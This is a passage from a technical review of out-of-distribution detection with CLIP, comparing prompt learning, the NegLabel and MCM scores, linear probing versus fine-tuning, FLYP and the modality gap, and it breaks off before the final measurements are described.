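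$$\mu=\mathbf{k}^{\top}(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{1},\qquad v=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where $G$ contains the similarities among the stored points, $\mathbf{k}$ their similarities to the new image, and $\sigma^2$ is a tiny noise term. Similarity between images falls off with distance, while similarity to text is the usual dot product. The combined prediction for a class gives the image process a weight of 0.15 and the text process 0.85. A softmax turns these predictions into probabilities $p_c$, and the detection score is

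$$S(x)=\max_c p_c\left(1+\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}\right)$$

with the largest and smallest variance over all classes. An ID image should lie near the stored images of one class and far from the rest, so its variances should differ widely. An OOD image should be far from all of them. This reasoning is about images, but the combined variance squares the weights, so it multiplies the image variance by 0.0225 and the text variance by 0.7225. The useful range may therefore owe a good deal to the text.

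Saito and colleagues used CLIP-B/16, 16 images per class and the four MOS sets, as Kim and Hwang did for prompt learning. Their baselines are close to Kim and Hwang's but not identical.

| Method, average FPR95 on MOS | Saito and colleagues | Kim and Hwang |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot MCM | 42.82% | 43.63% |
| CoOp | 37.21% | 36.59% with MCM |
| LoCoOp | 33.38% | 34.49% with MCM |
| GP-Adapter | 36.04% | not tested |
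| GP-Adapter with CoOp prompts | 31.39% | not tested |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp prompts | 30.23% | not tested |
| Zero-shot NegLabel | not tested | 27.97% |

GP-Adapter improves both kinds of learned prompt, and its accuracy stays within about 0.2 points of theirs. Most of the gain with LoCoOp comes from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 23.78% to 12.66%, while SUN got slightly worse and Places did not change. The gain also depends on a cap that limits how closely the image processes may fit the stored photographs. Without the cap, FPR95 was 33.12%, hardly better than LoCoOp alone, and with a stricter cap it was 33.43%. A user without OOD images would find it hard to choose the right cap. Even at its best, GP-Adapter does worse than zero-shot NegLabel did in Kim and Hwang's tests.

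### Why LoCoOp hurts NegLabel

Kim and Hwang found that NegLabel and LoCoOp work poorly together, even though NegLabel is the better zero-shot score and LoCoOp the better way to train for rejection. The middle columns show FPR95 on the four MOS sets, with LoCoOp trained on 16 images per class.

| Model and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
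| Zero-shot, MCM | 32.28% | 39.33% | 44.94% | 57.98% | 43.63% | 90.63% |
| LoCoOp, MCM | 23.08% | 33.39% | 40.74% | 40.75% | 34.49% | 92.59% |
| Zero-shot, NegLabel | 2.30% | 23.23% | 39.85% | 46.49% | 27.97% | 93.78% |
| LoCoOp, NegLabel | 3.19% | 46.63% | 55.44% | 46.03% | 37.83% | 91.83% |

Almost all of the decline is on SUN and Places, the two scene datasets. On OpenOOD v1.5, which contains neither, LoCoOp slightly lowered NegLabel's FPR95, from 75.85% to 71.27% on the near-OOD sets and from 26.14% to 25.62% on the far-OOD sets. More training images did not fix the problem on MOS. FPR95 was 42.31% with 256 images per class and 41.87% with the full training set, and by then results on Textures had worsened too.

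Because results on iNaturalist and Textures barely changed at 16 images per class, the scene images' scores must have risen relative to the threshold set on ID images. Many of these scenes contain ID objects, and a model trained to ignore backgrounds might be more sensitive to them. But LoCoOp with MCM rejects more scenes than the zero-shot model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A possible cause is that LoCoOp brings the class texts closer together. Kim and Hwang's uniformity measure, which is higher when embeddings are more spread out, falls from 1.320 for the ID class texts in the pretrained model to 0.904 after LoCoOp. This is an easy way to satisfy LoCoOp's entropy term, because training cannot change the patch embeddings, and a patch's similarities to the classes are more equal when the class texts resemble one another.

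The entropy term ignores how high that common similarity is, but NegLabel takes it into account. Suppose a scene initially fits one ID name moderately well and the other 999 poorly, and training makes it fit all 1,000 equally. In the invented figures below, all 10,000 negative labels have similarity 0.18 in both rows.

| Scene | Best ID name | Other ID names | MCM at τ = 1 | NegLabel score at τ = 0.01 |
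|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00107 | 0.17 |
| After training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00100 | 0.42 |

MCM falls because no name stands out, so it correctly scores the scene as more clearly OOD. NegLabel rises because it adds up the similarities to all the ID names, and a thousand mediocre matches add up to more than one fairly good match. NegLabel rises only if the common similarity also rises. If all 1,000 names had ended up at 0.18, the NegLabel score would have dropped to 0.09. LoCoOp's loss neither rewards nor prevents a rise in the common similarity.

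So far, the link between text spread and the failure is only a weak correlation. Kim and Hwang's method CMA also reduces the spread, to 0.993, yet it has the lowest average FPR95 with NegLabel in their comparison, so a low spread is not enough to make NegLabel fail. But CMA also changes the image encoder, which could compensate for closer texts, so reduced spread could still explain LoCoOp's failure.

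An experiment could separate the two explanations by training LoCoOp with an extra penalty that holds the spread of the class texts at 1.320, and CoOp with a penalty that lowers it to 0.904 without using background patches. If the spread is responsible, LoCoOp should recover on SUN and Places, and CoOp should fail there. The negative labels and the phrases around them would have to stay the same, since changing them could also alter the score. The experiment should also record the average similarity of the scene images to the ID names and to the negative labels. If LoCoOp raises similarity to the ID names more than to the negative labels, the account in the table above becomes much more plausible, whatever happens to the spread.

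### Choosing the training and the score together

The results of Bai and colleagues' own tests also depend on the score. They trained prompts on four images per class and compared three scores on iNaturalist, Places and Textures. MCM with only the class prompts had an average FPR95 of 49.28%, worse than the 44.46% for MCM without training, so the training would look harmful if judged by this score alone. Adding the OOD prompts to MCM lowered the average to 42.51%, and the score that matches the training loss lowered it to 26.08%.

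The image encoder can also change the result. Miyai and colleagues found that, with ResNet-50, LoCoOp with GL-MCM lowered average FPR95 from the zero-shot model's 42.22% to 34.45%. Saito and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, using MCM as the zero-shot baseline. In their tests, LoCoOp's FPR95 was 49.79%, no better than the baseline's 49.66% and worse than CoOp's 44.40%.

A loss term therefore has to be tested with the score the detector will use after training. Kim and Hwang's results give no reason to add LoCoOp's background term to a detector that uses NegLabel. With NegLabel, CoOp had a lower FPR95 than LoCoOp on MOS and on both groups of OpenOOD v1.5. CoOp's ID accuracy was also slightly higher.

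## Fine-tuning the image encoder alone

With prompt learning, CLIP-B/16 stayed at about 74% accuracy on ImageNet-1k regardless of the number of training images. Image-only fine-tuning instead replaces the class texts with a classifier trained on labelled images. Without the text encoder, a detector can't use MCM or NegLabel.

### Three ways to train a classifier on CLIP

The new classifier, or head, is usually a single linear layer. It turns the image features $f$ into one number per class, the logit $z_k=w_k\cdot f+b_k$. There are three common ways to train it:

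- Linear probing trains the head and keeps the encoder frozen.
- Full fine-tuning trains the head and the encoder together, normally starting from a head with random weights.
- Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the head alone first, then continues with both.

Linear probing takes little compute. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for ImageNet. Linear probing also brings most of the gain in accuracy over the zero-shot model's 66.60%. In Kim and Hwang's experiments, full fine-tuning was only 2.2 points more accurate than linear probing, and LP-FT did about as well as full fine-tuning.

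### How a random head can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that full fine-tuning damages features that were already good. They prove it for a simplified model that predicts a number $v^\top Bx$ from an input $x$, where the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the head. With training inputs in the rows of $X$ and their targets in $Y$, the squared error has the gradient

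$$\nabla_B L=2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A random head makes predictions far from the targets. The error in the brackets is large, and the encoder receives large updates before the head has learned anything useful.
2. The gradient ends in $X$, so it changes the encoder only along directions that occur in the training inputs. For a direction $u$ at right angles to all of them, $Xu=0$ and the feature $Bu$ stays as it was.
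3. Head and encoder change together. With very small training steps, $BB^\top-vv^\top$ stays constant, so the head cannot grow without the encoder changing as well.
4. The head ends up fitted to the altered features and is wrong for the unaltered ones.

A small invented example shows the size of the effect. The correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes a single feature, $0.71x_1+0.71x_2$, which is proportional to it. The head starts at zero, and all the training inputs have $x_2=0$.

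| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Head | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.62 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. Fine-tuning does this partly by stretching the feature along $x_1$, so its head is too small for $x_2$, where the correct answer is also 1. LP-FT would begin fine-tuning with a head of 1.41 and no training error, so the encoder would not change.

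Kumar and colleagues prove that the error outside the training directions stays above a fixed bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't remove it. Their proof that LP-FT avoids this error assumes perfect pretrained features.

Their experiments with real networks mostly agree with the theory. Over ten tests, full fine-tuning had higher accuracy than linear probing on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%). LP-FT was best on both, at 85.7% and 68.9%. With CLIP-B/16 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, was 52.4% after full fine-tuning and 70.6% after linear probing. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than linear probing on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original data, and also did better when the pretrained features were poor.

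### Does the argument apply to new classes?

Kumar and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean covariate shift, where the classes are known but the conditions have changed. Their theorem is about labeling such images correctly. An image from a new class has no correct label, and the detector only has to give it a low score.

The same distortion could therefore help detection. In the example above, linear probing gives both inputs an output of 1, while full fine-tuning gives 1 to the familiar input and 0.62 to the unfamiliar one. That weaker response is a mistake if the unfamiliar input is a beagle photographed in the dark, but useful for detection if it is a sparrow.

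It is also unclear how well the simplified model describes a real encoder. The proof assumes that the training inputs leave some directions uncovered. ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training images, but a photograph at CLIP's usual resolution has only about 150,000 pixel values, so a linear model on raw pixels might have no uncovered directions. Kumar and colleagues suggest counting the network's weights instead of its inputs, but leave this to future work.

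The paper's measurements show a milder effect than its theory describes. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but those of the shifted images still moved almost 90% as far. In the simplified model, features outside the training directions do not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features about a twentieth as much as fine-tuning did.

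### Scores that need no text

Kim and Hwang tested image-only fine-tuning with three scores computed from the logits. MSP, the top softmax probability $\max_k p_k$, depends only on the differences between logits.

The energy score keeps the overall level as well:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/T}$$

At the usual temperature $T=1$, the energy score is close to the largest logit. Suppose an image of a Bengal cat has logits of 12 and 9 for two classes, and an image of a sparrow has 5 and 2. MSP is 95% for both, but the energy scores are 12.05 and 5.05.

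ODIN returns to the softmax and makes two changes. It divides the logits by a high temperature, for example 1,000, and it nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\log\max_k p_k(x;T)\right),\qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x)=\max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

The high temperature works as it does in MCM. The nudge helps if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

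The table gives Kim and Hwang's results for CLIP-B/16 on MOS. The three score columns show average FPR95. All three models had their best AUROC with ODIN.

| Model | MSP | Energy | ODIN | AUROC with ODIN | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 59.37% | 57.72% | 46.14% | 89.72% | 79.22% |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.20% | 49.74% | 39.53% | 90.40% | 81.44% |
| LP-FT | 61.35% | 46.31% | 44.93% | 88.06% | 81.48% |

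Zero-shot NegLabel, with an average FPR95 of 27.97% and an AUROC of 93.78%, is better than all of them. Even with ODIN, the fully fine-tuned model has a higher FPR95 than NegLabel on each of the four sets. The gap is widest on iNaturalist (19.05% against 2.30%) and narrowest on Textures (52.89% against 46.49%). But MOS contains mostly classes that are far from the in-distribution ones, and on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, full fine-tuning with energy had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison.

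Feature distortion does not explain this pattern well. LP-FT changes the features less than full fine-tuning does, so if distortion were the main problem, LP-FT should detect better. It does with MSP and energy, but it is 5.4 points worse with ODIN, the best-performing score for both models.

### Changed features and discarded text

Full fine-tuning changes the image features and discards the text, and either change could harm detection. Linear probing helps separate these effects because it also discards the text but leaves the features unchanged.

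The best linear probe has an FPR95 of 46.14%, about 18 points worse than zero-shot NegLabel, even though both use the same encoder. Training the encoder as well lowers FPR95 to 39.53% with ODIN, and energy improves by a similar amount. In these results, changing the features recovers part of the performance lost by dropping the text. Only MSP gets worse, perhaps because training also widens the gaps between logits for OOD images, as it seemed to do in prompt learning.

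Most of the loss comes from giving up the negative labels, not the class names. MCM, which uses only the class names, has an FPR95 of 43.63% and an AUROC of 90.63%. The linear probe with ODIN is slightly worse on both metrics. Full fine-tuning with ODIN has a better FPR95 than MCM and nearly the same AUROC.

Adaloglou and colleagues had even better results from a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-B model. With the energy score, it averages 44.0% FPR95 and 90.6% AUROC on the four MOS sets, almost exactly the same as MCM. Kim and Hwang measured 57.72% and 85.83% with the same score. The encoder is frozen in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how the head was trained. Kim and Hwang used 10 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Adaloglou and colleagues used 100 passes with a rate of 0.032. The two versions of this baseline differ by almost 14 points in FPR95, which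 is more than most of the differences between methods in the table above.

The text encoder can also help produce training labels before it is discarded. In pseudo-label probing, Adaloglou and colleagues used CLIP to match each training image to its closest class name, then trained a linear head on these pseudo-labels. With their largest model, ViT-G, AUROC on NINCO rose from 83.4% for a softmax over the class names to 88.7% for the new head with energy. True labels raised it only slightly more, to 90.4%. The head trained on pseudo-labels was just 0.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot classifier, so better classification can hardly explain the improvement. With the much smaller ViT-B, pseudo-label probing helped on NINCO and iNaturalist but hurt on SUN.

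### Larger CLIP models

Adaloglou and colleagues also compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on larger versions of CLIP. FPR95 in the table is the average of the separate results for the four MOS sets.

| Image encoder | Parameters | MOS FPR95, fine-tuned, MSP | MOS FPR95, probe, energy | NINCO AUROC, fine-tuned, MSP | NINCO AUROC, probe, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 53.8% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
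| ViT-L | 303 million | 46.8% | 34.3% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| ViT-H | 631 million | 44.3% | 26.1% | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| ViT-G | 1.84 billion | not tested | 25.1% | not tested | 90.4% |

The probe improves greatly with encoder size. With ViT-H, it uses no text yet does slightly better on MOS than ungrouped zero-shot NegLabel with CLIP-B/16. NegLabel gained less than a point from a larger encoder in tests by Peng and colleagues. However, ViT-H and ViT-G were also pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million, so the extra data may explain part of the probe's improvement.

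From these results, Adaloglou and colleagues conclude that linear probing outperforms fine-tuning by a large margin, on average 7.3 points of AUROC for ViT-H. But they scored the probe with energy and the fine-tuned model with MSP. Scoring Kim and Hwang's models the same way would also favour the probe, by 8.5 points of FPR95 (57.72% against 66.20%). When both of those models are scored with energy, full fine-tuning is 8.0 points better.

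For large encoders, the choice of score probably explains only part of the gap. Even with MSP, the ViT-G probe had an AUROC of 89.1% on NINCO, about five points higher than the fine-tuned ViT-H with the same score. Adaloglou and colleagues also tested three encoders pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, using energy throughout. Fine-tuning them on ImageNet-1k lowered AUROC on NINCO by 3.0 to 6.6 points. These encoders had learned to tell apart many classes outside ImageNet-1k, including some that occur in NINCO, so fine-tuning could hurt their detection more than that of an encoder trained on captions.

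### Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection

Adaloglou and colleagues found that ID accuracy predicted detection performance across the pretrained CLIP models they studied, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.92 on each of four benchmarks. They measured both without fine-tuning, by comparing each test image with its nearest neighbours among the training images. This design should produce some correlation, because features that place an image near others of its class help with both tasks.

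The correlation holds across different pretrained encoders, so it doesn't show that training one encoder to higher accuracy improves its detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the effect of training directly in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, though with ResNet-50 rather than CLIP. They applied 21 detection scores to 56 versions of the network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19% and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it.

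The decline was steep for some scores that reshape the network's activations and absent for others. Training recipes that blend images, such as MixUp, narrowed the range of the highest logits and made ID and OOD images overlap more. This hurt scores based on outputs more than those based on distances between features. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) similarly found that the type of pretraining strongly affects which score works best on a fine-tuned vision transformer, the kind of network used in CLIP-B/16.

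### Encoders trained without text

Kim and Hwang conclude that text plays a crucial role in detection, but their image-only results all use logits. A detector can also compare the image features themselves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using several newer encoders of about the same size as CLIP-B/16. One was DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. With DINOv2, an image's score was the distance from its features to those of its nearest neighbours among the ID training images (KNN).

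Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 with KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.27% on MOS, close to that of zero-shot NegLabel. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, had 54.23% with the best of four scores, one of which was KNN. A detector can do well on MOS without text, but the image features of CLIP-style models seem less suited to this. DINOv2 with KNN needs the ID training images, unlike NegLabel, which needs only names.

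DINOv2 has no alignment with text that fine-tuning could damage, so it shows the effect on the image features more clearly. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k, detection got worse on three of the four MOS sets, which they attribute to the features becoming less general. Feature distortion may therefore do more harm when detection relies on distances between very good features than it did with CLIP and ODIN.

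They then changed the training to suit detection. They divide the ImageNet classes into groups and give each group its own copy of the encoder's last block, called an expert. A router sends each image to one expert, which learns to tell apart the classes in its group and to assign everything else to an "outside" class. Images from the other groups serve as examples of that class, so training the experts to reject images requires no OOD data. The method also blends training images, but less strongly for classes the model already recognises well.

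The experts alone lowered FPR95 from 29.27% to 22.59%, and adding the blending lowered it to 17.01%, with an ID accuracy of 86.40%. That FPR95 is lower than any in Kim and Hwang's main MOS comparison, but it comes from a different pretrained encoder. When applied to CLIP, the same approach reached an FPR95 of 20.02%, but it used CLIPN's text-based score, and accuracy was only 68.56%.

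## Fine-tuning both encoders, and why the text knowledge is underused

Unlike image-only fine-tuning, fine-tuning both encoders keeps the text encoder, so a detector can still use MCM and NegLabel afterwards. It also reaches slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Its effect on detection is less clear, and Kim and Hwang argue that it leaves much of CLIP's pretrained text knowledge unused.

### FLYP continues CLIP's pretraining

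The simplest version is FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain". Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, turn labelled images into image-text pairs and continue training CLIP on them with its original contrastive loss. On ImageNet, each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of 512 labelled images.
2. It gives each image a caption containing its class name, chosen at random from a list of templates such as "a photo of a small beagle".
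3. The contrastive loss compares all the images with all the captions.
4. The gradient updates both encoders.

FLYP adds no classifier head, and the fine-tuned model labels images in the same way as the zero-shot model.

For each image, the loss treats all the other images' captions in the batch as wrong, even those that name the same class. With 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images in a batch of 512 share their class with at least one other image. If two images show beagles, the model is trained to match each with its own caption and reject the other's. Removing these contradictory terms unexpectedly lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a tissue dataset with only two classes.

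FLYP reached 82.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.4% for full fine-tuning of the image encoder and 81.8% for LP-FT. Its lead over full fine-tuning was larger on five ImageNet variants that show known classes under changed conditions, where FLYP averaged 60.2% and full fine-tuning averaged 54.8%, below the zero-shot model's 58.7%. Goyal and colleagues initialized the classifier head for full fine-tuning from the class-name embeddings, so a random head can't be the only reason full fine-tuning loses accuracy on shifted images.

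Goyal and colleagues also tested what gives FLYP its advantage. On iWildCam, the wildlife dataset, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy over all class names lowered the score on familiar cameras by 2 points, and freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet. They conclude that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly, but leave open why. All these tests measured classification, so they don't show which part of FLYP affects OOD detection.

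### Slightly lower AUROC, better FPR95

In Kim and Hwang's experiments, FLYP raised ID accuracy from 66.60% to 82.58%. The table compares the FLYP model with the pretrained model, both using NegLabel without grouping.

| OOD images | FPR95, zero-shot | FPR95, FLYP | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.30% | 3.16% | 99.37% | 99.31% |
| SUN | 23.23% | 23.48% | 95.14% | 94.82% |
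| Places | 39.85% | 37.23% | 90.98% | 90.86% |
| Textures | 46.49% | 41.70% | 89.64% | 89.27% |
| MOS average | 27.97% | 26.39% | 93.78% | 93.57% |
| OpenOOD v1.5, far-OOD | 26.14% | 21.26% | 94.34% | 94.86% |
| OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD | 75.85% | 63.66% | 74.21% | 81.96% |

Kim and Hwang emphasise that FLYP has a lower AUROC on all four MOS sets, but the average difference is only 0.21 points, and FPR95 improves by 1.58. On Places and Textures, FLYP accepts fewer OOD images at the usual threshold, which keeps 95% of the ID images. A user of that threshold would prefer FLYP on these two sets, although its lower AUROC means that it must accept more OOD images at some other thresholds. On OpenOOD v1.5, FLYP is better on both metrics in both groups.

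On Textures, FLYP's AUROC is 0.37 points below the zero-shot model's in the MOS version but 0.48 points above it in the OpenOOD version (91.04% against 90.56%). OpenOOD's smaller set of ID test images is unlikely to explain this difference, because the iNaturalist results are almost identical in the two benchmarks. The two versions of Textures probably contain different images, although Kim and Hwang list 5,640 images for both. If fewer photographs in OpenOOD's version contain ID objects, FLYP may score below the zero-shot model on the MOS version partly because it recognises those objects better.

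Changing the prompt can shift FLYP's AUROC by more than the 0.21-point deficit. Kim and Hwang trained and tested FLYP with three prompts, and its AUROC was 93.57% with "The nice [label]", 93.62% with the class name alone and 92.63% with "a photo of a [label]". The last prompt also raised FPR95 to 30.04%, worse than the zero-shot result. With the negative labels in groups, FLYP again had a slightly lower AUROC than the zero-shot model (94.08% against 94.31%) and a better FPR95 (23.48% against 24.35%). Kim and Hwang did not repeat the FLYP training with other random seeds, so it is hard to tell whether such a small difference is real.

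FLYP added 16 points of accuracy but brought little or no improvement on MOS, though these results don't show that it damages detection. The limited improvement is the more interesting part of Kim and Hwang's complaint, and they attribute it to the modality gap.

### What the modality gap is

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space they share. They define the gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

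$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}y_k$$

For 5,000 captioned photographs, this difference had a length of 0.82. Its square can also be written in terms of cosine similarities:

$$\|\Delta\|^2=\overline{x\cdot x'}+\overline{y\cdot y'}-2\,\overline{x\cdot y}$$

The bars stand for averages over all pairs, so the gap is large when images are much more similar to other images, and texts to other texts, than images are to texts. A photograph of a beagle can be closer to a photograph of a teapot than to the word "beagle". Classification still works because it only requires the photograph to be closer to "beagle" than to the other class names.

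Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that a neural network tends to put its outputs into a narrow cone, whatever the input. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the two encoders' outputs start far apart. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a random layer that sets negative values to zero makes two inputs more similar with high probability. This explains why deep networks have narrow cones.

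Training then fails to bring the two cones together. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the contrastive loss rose at the model's own temperature of 0.01. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two models from scratch on captioned photographs at temperature 0.01. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings to match the images, which left almost no gap, but training widened it to 0.75. The starting position and the loss therefore both contribute to the gap.

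### Competing explanations for the gap

Later papers disagree about which cause matters most. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even after the other proposed causes are removed, and therefore calls it a "contrastive gap". *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) repeated this experiment with pairs of images and found a much larger gap when the two images contained unequal information. Captions create a similar imbalance because they leave out most of what a photograph shows. The same paper found that the contrastive loss almost closed the gap when the embeddings were optimised directly, without encoders. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) notes that earlier toy experiments on temperature and initialisation did not explain theoretically why the gap appears.

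*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) isolates the effect of the loss more cleanly by training two encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. They had the same design and starting weights, so there was no gap at the start and no difference between images and text. Training created a gap of 0.75 at temperature 0.01, but only 0.07 at temperature 0.09.

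They explain this through the model's mistakes. At a low temperature, the loss for a wrongly matched pair is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\max_j s_j-s_y}{\tau}$$

where $s_y$ is the similarity to the correct partner and $\max_j s_j$ the similarity to the best-matching one. If the model cannot correct the ranking, it can still reduce the loss by pulling all the similarities closer together. The partners then form a tight cluster some distance from the image. This agrees with a simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which mismatched pairs were necessary for the loss to resist closing the gap. FLYP's contradictory captions might have a similar effect, because the model cannot reliably tell which beagle belongs to which caption.

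Fine-tuning at a low temperature is therefore unlikely to remove the gap. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned both CLIP encoders on captioned photographs with the standard loss, starting at temperature 0.01, the final gap was 0.88. Raising the temperature to 0.70 during training reduced the gap to 0.02, but zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% at the low temperature.

A smaller modality gap is not necessarily better. Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings to change the gap and found that accuracy was highest with a gap larger than CLIP's on CIFAR-10 and smaller than CLIP's on satellite images. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists two earlier studies in which narrowing the gap after training could reduce performance.

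### Why the gap might hurt NegLabel

Kim and Hwang argue that the gap matters more for detection with negative labels than for classification. If all texts form one cluster far from the images, the class names stay near the negative labels, and an image may be about as close to the negative labels as to the class names. FLYP uses the same loss as CLIP, so in their view it keeps this arrangement and gains little from the negative labels.

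They trace the problem to the denominator of the loss. For an image with similarity $s_y$ to its own caption, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{s_y}{\tau}+\log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$$

The first term pulls the correct caption towards the image. The second pushes all captions away, including the correct one, and Kim and Hwang conclude that texts end up in a cluster separate from the images. But the derivatives of the loss with respect to the similarities $s_j$ add up to zero. Each derivative is $p_j/\tau$, where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of that caption, minus $1/\tau$ for the correct one, and the probabilities add up to one. The loss therefore changes the differences between similarities without directly pushing their overall level up or down.

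Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a separate argument against using text embeddings to represent classes. They prove that the best class representatives for labelled images are combinations of image embeddings. A text embedding $r$ may lie partly outside the space that such combinations can reach. If $Pr$ is the part inside that space, the squared distance from $r$ to the best representative is at least $2(1-\|Pr\|)$, so adding training images cannot remove the mismatch while $\|Pr\|$ stays below one.

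For ImageNet, however, this bound is probably uninformative. CLIP-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent image embeddings span the whole space, and the training set has over a million images. If its embeddings do span the space, then $Pr=r$ and the bound is zero. Text embeddings may still be poor representatives, but the theorem doesn't prove it for a dataset this large.

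### What the loss leaves undetermined

A short derivation, which is not in Kim and Hwang's paper, shows more exactly how contrastive fine-tuning could leave NegLabel worse off. Let $s_{kj}$ be the similarity between the $k$-th training image and the $j$-th caption in a batch, and add the same constant $c$ to all of them. The probability of the correct caption is then

$$\frac{e^{(s_{kk}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{kj}+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}$$

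The constant cancels in this half of the loss and in the other half, which compares one caption with all the images. Mager and colleagues use the same property to subtract the average similarity from every term without changing the loss.

NegLabel behaves differently because its denominator also contains the negative labels, which FLYP does not train on. Let $A$ be an image's summed exponentiated similarity to the ID names and $N$ the same sum for the negative labels. If only the ID similarities change by $c$, the odds that the score assigns to "ID" become

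$$\frac{S_{\text{NegLabel}}}{1-S_{\text{NegLabel}}}=e^{c/\tau}\,\frac{A}{N}$$

At temperature 0.01, lowering the ID similarities by 0.06 divides these odds by $e^{6}$, or about 403. The invented example below applies this shift to the similarities of two ID names and leaves the similarity of the one negative label unchanged.

| Image | ID names | Negative label | MCM at τ = 1 | NegLabel at τ = 0.01 |
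|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.520 | 0.993 |
| ID image after the shift | 0.24, 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.520 | 0.269 |
| OOD image | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.510 | 0.273 |
| OOD image after the shift | 0.18, 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.510 | 0.001 |

The ID image keeps a probability of 99.97% for its correct class at CLIP's temperature, so accuracy and training loss don't reveal the problem. MCM doesn't change at any temperature either, because it is a softmax over the ID names alone and the constant cancels there too. But the NegLabel score drops from 0.993 to 0.269.

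If the same shift lowers every image's score, it divides all the odds by the same number, so ungrouped NegLabel keeps its ranking. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, although a user who kept the old threshold would reject many ID images. In the table, the shifted ID image still scores far above the shifted OOD image. The ranking can change only if the shift differs between images. If it affects the ID image but not the OOD image, the ID image scores 0.269 and the OOD image scores 0.273, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

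If an image's similarities to the ID names and the negative labels all fall by 0.06, the shift cancels in NegLabel too, so a modality gap that separates images equally from all texts doesn't affect the score. The gap can matter only if it shifts the ID names relative to the negative labels, and does so differently for ID and OOD images.

The derivation shows that the loss permits such a change, but it doesn't show that training causes it. An encoder may also be unable to produce an exact constant shift, because embeddings have length one and depend on shared network weights. Liang and colleagues saw the loss rise when they moved the embeddings, but the move changed the differences between similarities as well as their overall level.

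### What the measurements show about FLYP

Kim and Hwang support their diagnosis with two measures of the embeddings, taken on the ImageNet validation images:

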